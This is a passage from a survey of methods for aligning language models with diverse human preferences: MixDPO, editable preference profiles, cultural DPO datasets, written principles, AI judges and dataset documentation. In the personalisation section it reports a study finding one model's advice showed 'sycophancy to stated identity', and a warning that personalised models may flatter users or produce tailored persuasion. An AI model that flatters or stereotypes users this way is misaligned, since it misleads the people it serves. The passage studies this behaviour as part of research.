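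Win rates from GPT-4 Turbo don't show whether different groups of people are better served. To test that, Imai and colleagues measured how much more likely the policy was to write the chosen answer than the rejected one. With ordinary DPO, this margin tended to be smaller than average for groups with few annotators. On PRISM, MixDPO raised the average margin when each group counted equally, without lowering the overall average.

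MixDPO has a more basic limit. Because β is always positive, the method can model differences in how strongly people prefer the better answer, but not disagreement about which answer is better. In the example of the cousin's loan, it would treat group B's preference for lending the money as weak or noisy agreement with group A. A wide learned range of β may be more useful as a warning, like a wide spread in a distributional reward model. The range stayed wider on PRISM and Community Alignment than on HH-RLHF, though careless annotation might also widen it.

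### Letting people correct the inferences

A comparison doesn't record why someone chose an answer, so a reward model can learn the wrong reason. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) describe the reasons a model has inferred in plain language and let people correct them, in *From Weights to Words*.

The method draws pairs of options, such as two films, and asks a language model for reasons to choose each one. The language model condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "emotional depth". It then compares options on each dimension, which gives every option a score. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the text embeddings that best predicts those scores. The method represents a person's preferences as a short list of weights on these dimensions.

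After each choice, the person sees up to three guesses, such as that they love emotional films. In one version they keep or delete each guess, and in another they change its strength. The final weights θ minimise

choice loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − e‖²,

where e summarises the person's edits and μ sets how much they count. With few choices, the edits have a strong influence. As choices accumulate, they matter less.

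Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, each making 20 choices. The named dimensions predicted people's other choices better than the same number of random directions did, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Deleting wrong guesses added 4.5 points for dilemmas but nothing for films. Changing their strength added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films.

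People preferred the edited summaries of their tastes in every case, including the one where editing hadn't improved the predictions, so users' approval of a profile doesn't prove that it is accurate.

There is less evidence that the method works for chatbots. Its dimensions captured 14–17% of the variation among dilemmas, films and wines but only 6% among language-model answers, and no participants tested the method on language-model answers. Dimensions can matter to people without explaining much variation, so the 6% isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a short list of dimensions may miss a lot. Still, letting annotators correct guesses about their preferences might have prevented the misleading sustainability pattern in Community Alignment, because they could have said they objected only to irrelevant environmental advice.

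Other methods learn about a new person from their choices alone. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses low-rank reward modelling, which learns a few shared scoring functions from a large dataset and describes each annotator by a set of weights on them. Once the functions are fixed, a handful of comparisons can set a new person's weights. This works only if the original dataset includes annotator IDs and some mixture of the annotators' tastes resembles the new person's.

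### New comparisons, adapted data or written principles?

A fairly small local dataset can be more useful than a large general one. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) had native speakers rate answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, then trained four models with DPO. The training sets had 1,513, 644 and 757 questions, but worked better than general preference sets 3 to 17 times larger. Gemma 2 9B's average score for Arab culture rose from 5.3 to 5.8 on a ten-point scale.

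The larger sets weren't about culture, and most were machine translations of synthetic English data, so the result shows the value of relevant questions at least as much as the value of local annotators. Guo and colleagues conclude that weak base models gain little. For example, Mistral 7B's Japanese score rose only from 2.34 to 2.35. But Llama 3.1 8B, which also had a low starting score, made the largest gain, from 3.8 to 4.9 on Chinese culture.

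New preference data can have the same problems as borrowed data, on a smaller scale. For example, two people rated most of CARE's Arabic answers, and they can't represent every Arab country. A developer collecting new data would also need varied candidate responses, which could come from a method such as negatively correlated sampling.

Adapting old data is cheaper than collecting new data, and sometimes it is enough. If the developer knows exactly which preference is wrong, relabelling the affected comparisons or letting a feature's weight vary by annotator may fix it. Describing the users in the prompt is less promising, because it barely changed the scores of older reward models.

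A developer who uses written principles doesn't have to infer values from people's choices. Chalkidis notes that when Anthropic introduced Claude 2, it contrasted the "explicit values" of a constitution with values that human feedback determines implicitly. The Nairobi bank could write a rule that its chatbot must state a loan's full cost before recommending it. Customers and regulators could read the rule and object to it, which they can't do with a reward model's weights. The rule would also still apply if most customers preferred a breezier answer.

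Someone still has to decide what a principle means. "Be polite" doesn't specify whether a frank refusal is rude in Nairobi, and an AI judge applying the rule may rely on norms of politeness it learned elsewhere. Chalkidis also found that developers rarely explain how to rank conflicting principles, and that in half of the projects surveyed they didn't say who had chosen the aims.

High agreement between AI judges and one group of people doesn't show how well the AI labels would match users from a different group. Supporters of AI judges can cite *TaP* (2025), in which human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time and with AI labels up to 90% of the time. The AI models agreed with one another over 90% of the time, but models may agree because they share a bias.

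The bank's test can help it decide whether to collect new comparisons. If the reward model fails because it misinterprets customers' slang, unlabelled messages may be enough to fix it. If it interprets the slang correctly but customers want different answers than the original annotators did, the bank needs new comparisons. In either case, the bank should put its rules about fees, fraud and safety in writing, because it has to justify them whatever its customers prefer.

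### Personalisation and stereotypes

Adapting a model to a country can simply replace one group's average with another's. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) criticises cultural benchmarks that treat a nation as one culture and so hide its ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. Oh and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their method. They also note that their data are entirely in English, so a "Chilean" reward model learned from Chileans writing in a foreign language.

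Finished chat models already make assumptions based on nationality. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* tested three models, and all of them changed their advice considerably when the user named a country. The study calls one model's behaviour "sycophancy to stated identity" because its advice followed the stated country whatever language the user wrote in. A Nigerian who wants to leave the family business might get advice about duty to parents just because they mentioned where they live.

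These assumptions also seem coarse. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports that models predicted survey answers better for countries such as India and China, which differ sharply from English-speaking countries. For Britain, Canada and the United States, naming the country in the prompt changed the predictions a lot but often barely improved their accuracy.

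Adapting a model to each individual avoids national stereotypes but creates other risks. A model that learns someone's politics from their choices may tell them what they want to hear. Oh et al. warn that the same techniques could produce persuasion or misinformation tailored to a region. Asking people directly about their preferences, and letting them see and change their answers, is safer than guessing from their nationality.

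### What the documentation should record

Good records would let a developer reusing a dataset check for many of these problems before training. *AIR* (2025) divides a preference dataset into instructions, response pairs and annotations, which correspond closely to the three shifts. The ten questions in Chalkidis's survey could also serve as a checklist. They include who chose the aims, how annotators were trained and whether anyone filtered the data. Developers had answered such questions well for only three of the six model families, and only for the early models in those families.

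| Part of the dataset | What to record | Why a later user needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The aims, who set them, and known unsuitable uses | To avoid training on choices made for another purpose |
| Prompts | Who wrote them, in what language, for what product, and how the developer selected them | To check for prompt shift |
| Responses | The models and settings that produced them, and any attempt to vary them | To check for response shift and see which preferences could appear |
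| Annotators | A code for each person, how they were recruited, and relevant traits they agreed to share | To allow for repeated choices by one person and to test groups separately |
| Choices | The exact instructions, every individual label, ties, strength of preference and any reasons given | To measure human agreement |
| Processing | Each filter, merge and relabelling, with the original labels kept | To recover disagreement that cleaning removed |

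The processing row is easy to overlook. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five annotations per comparison and kept the three that agreed most. A developer who measured human agreement on those three alone would get an inflated figure, and might reject a reward model that was as good as a typical annotator. HH-RLHF leaves out comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest preference, so it contains little evidence about cases where either answer would be acceptable.

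Detailed records can also reveal who the annotators are. A country, an age, a religion and a few dozen conversations may be enough to identify someone. A developer can reduce the risk by replacing names with codes and exact ages with broad age bands, and can keep the most sensitive traits private while publishing results for each group.

The most useful addition to a preference dataset would be a few hundred pairs of answers that many annotators have judged under the published instructions. A developer reusing the dataset could then ask people from the target group to judge the same pairs under the same instructions. If the two groups' judgments differed by more than the margin of error, that would be direct evidence of preference shift, since the prompts and answers would be identical.
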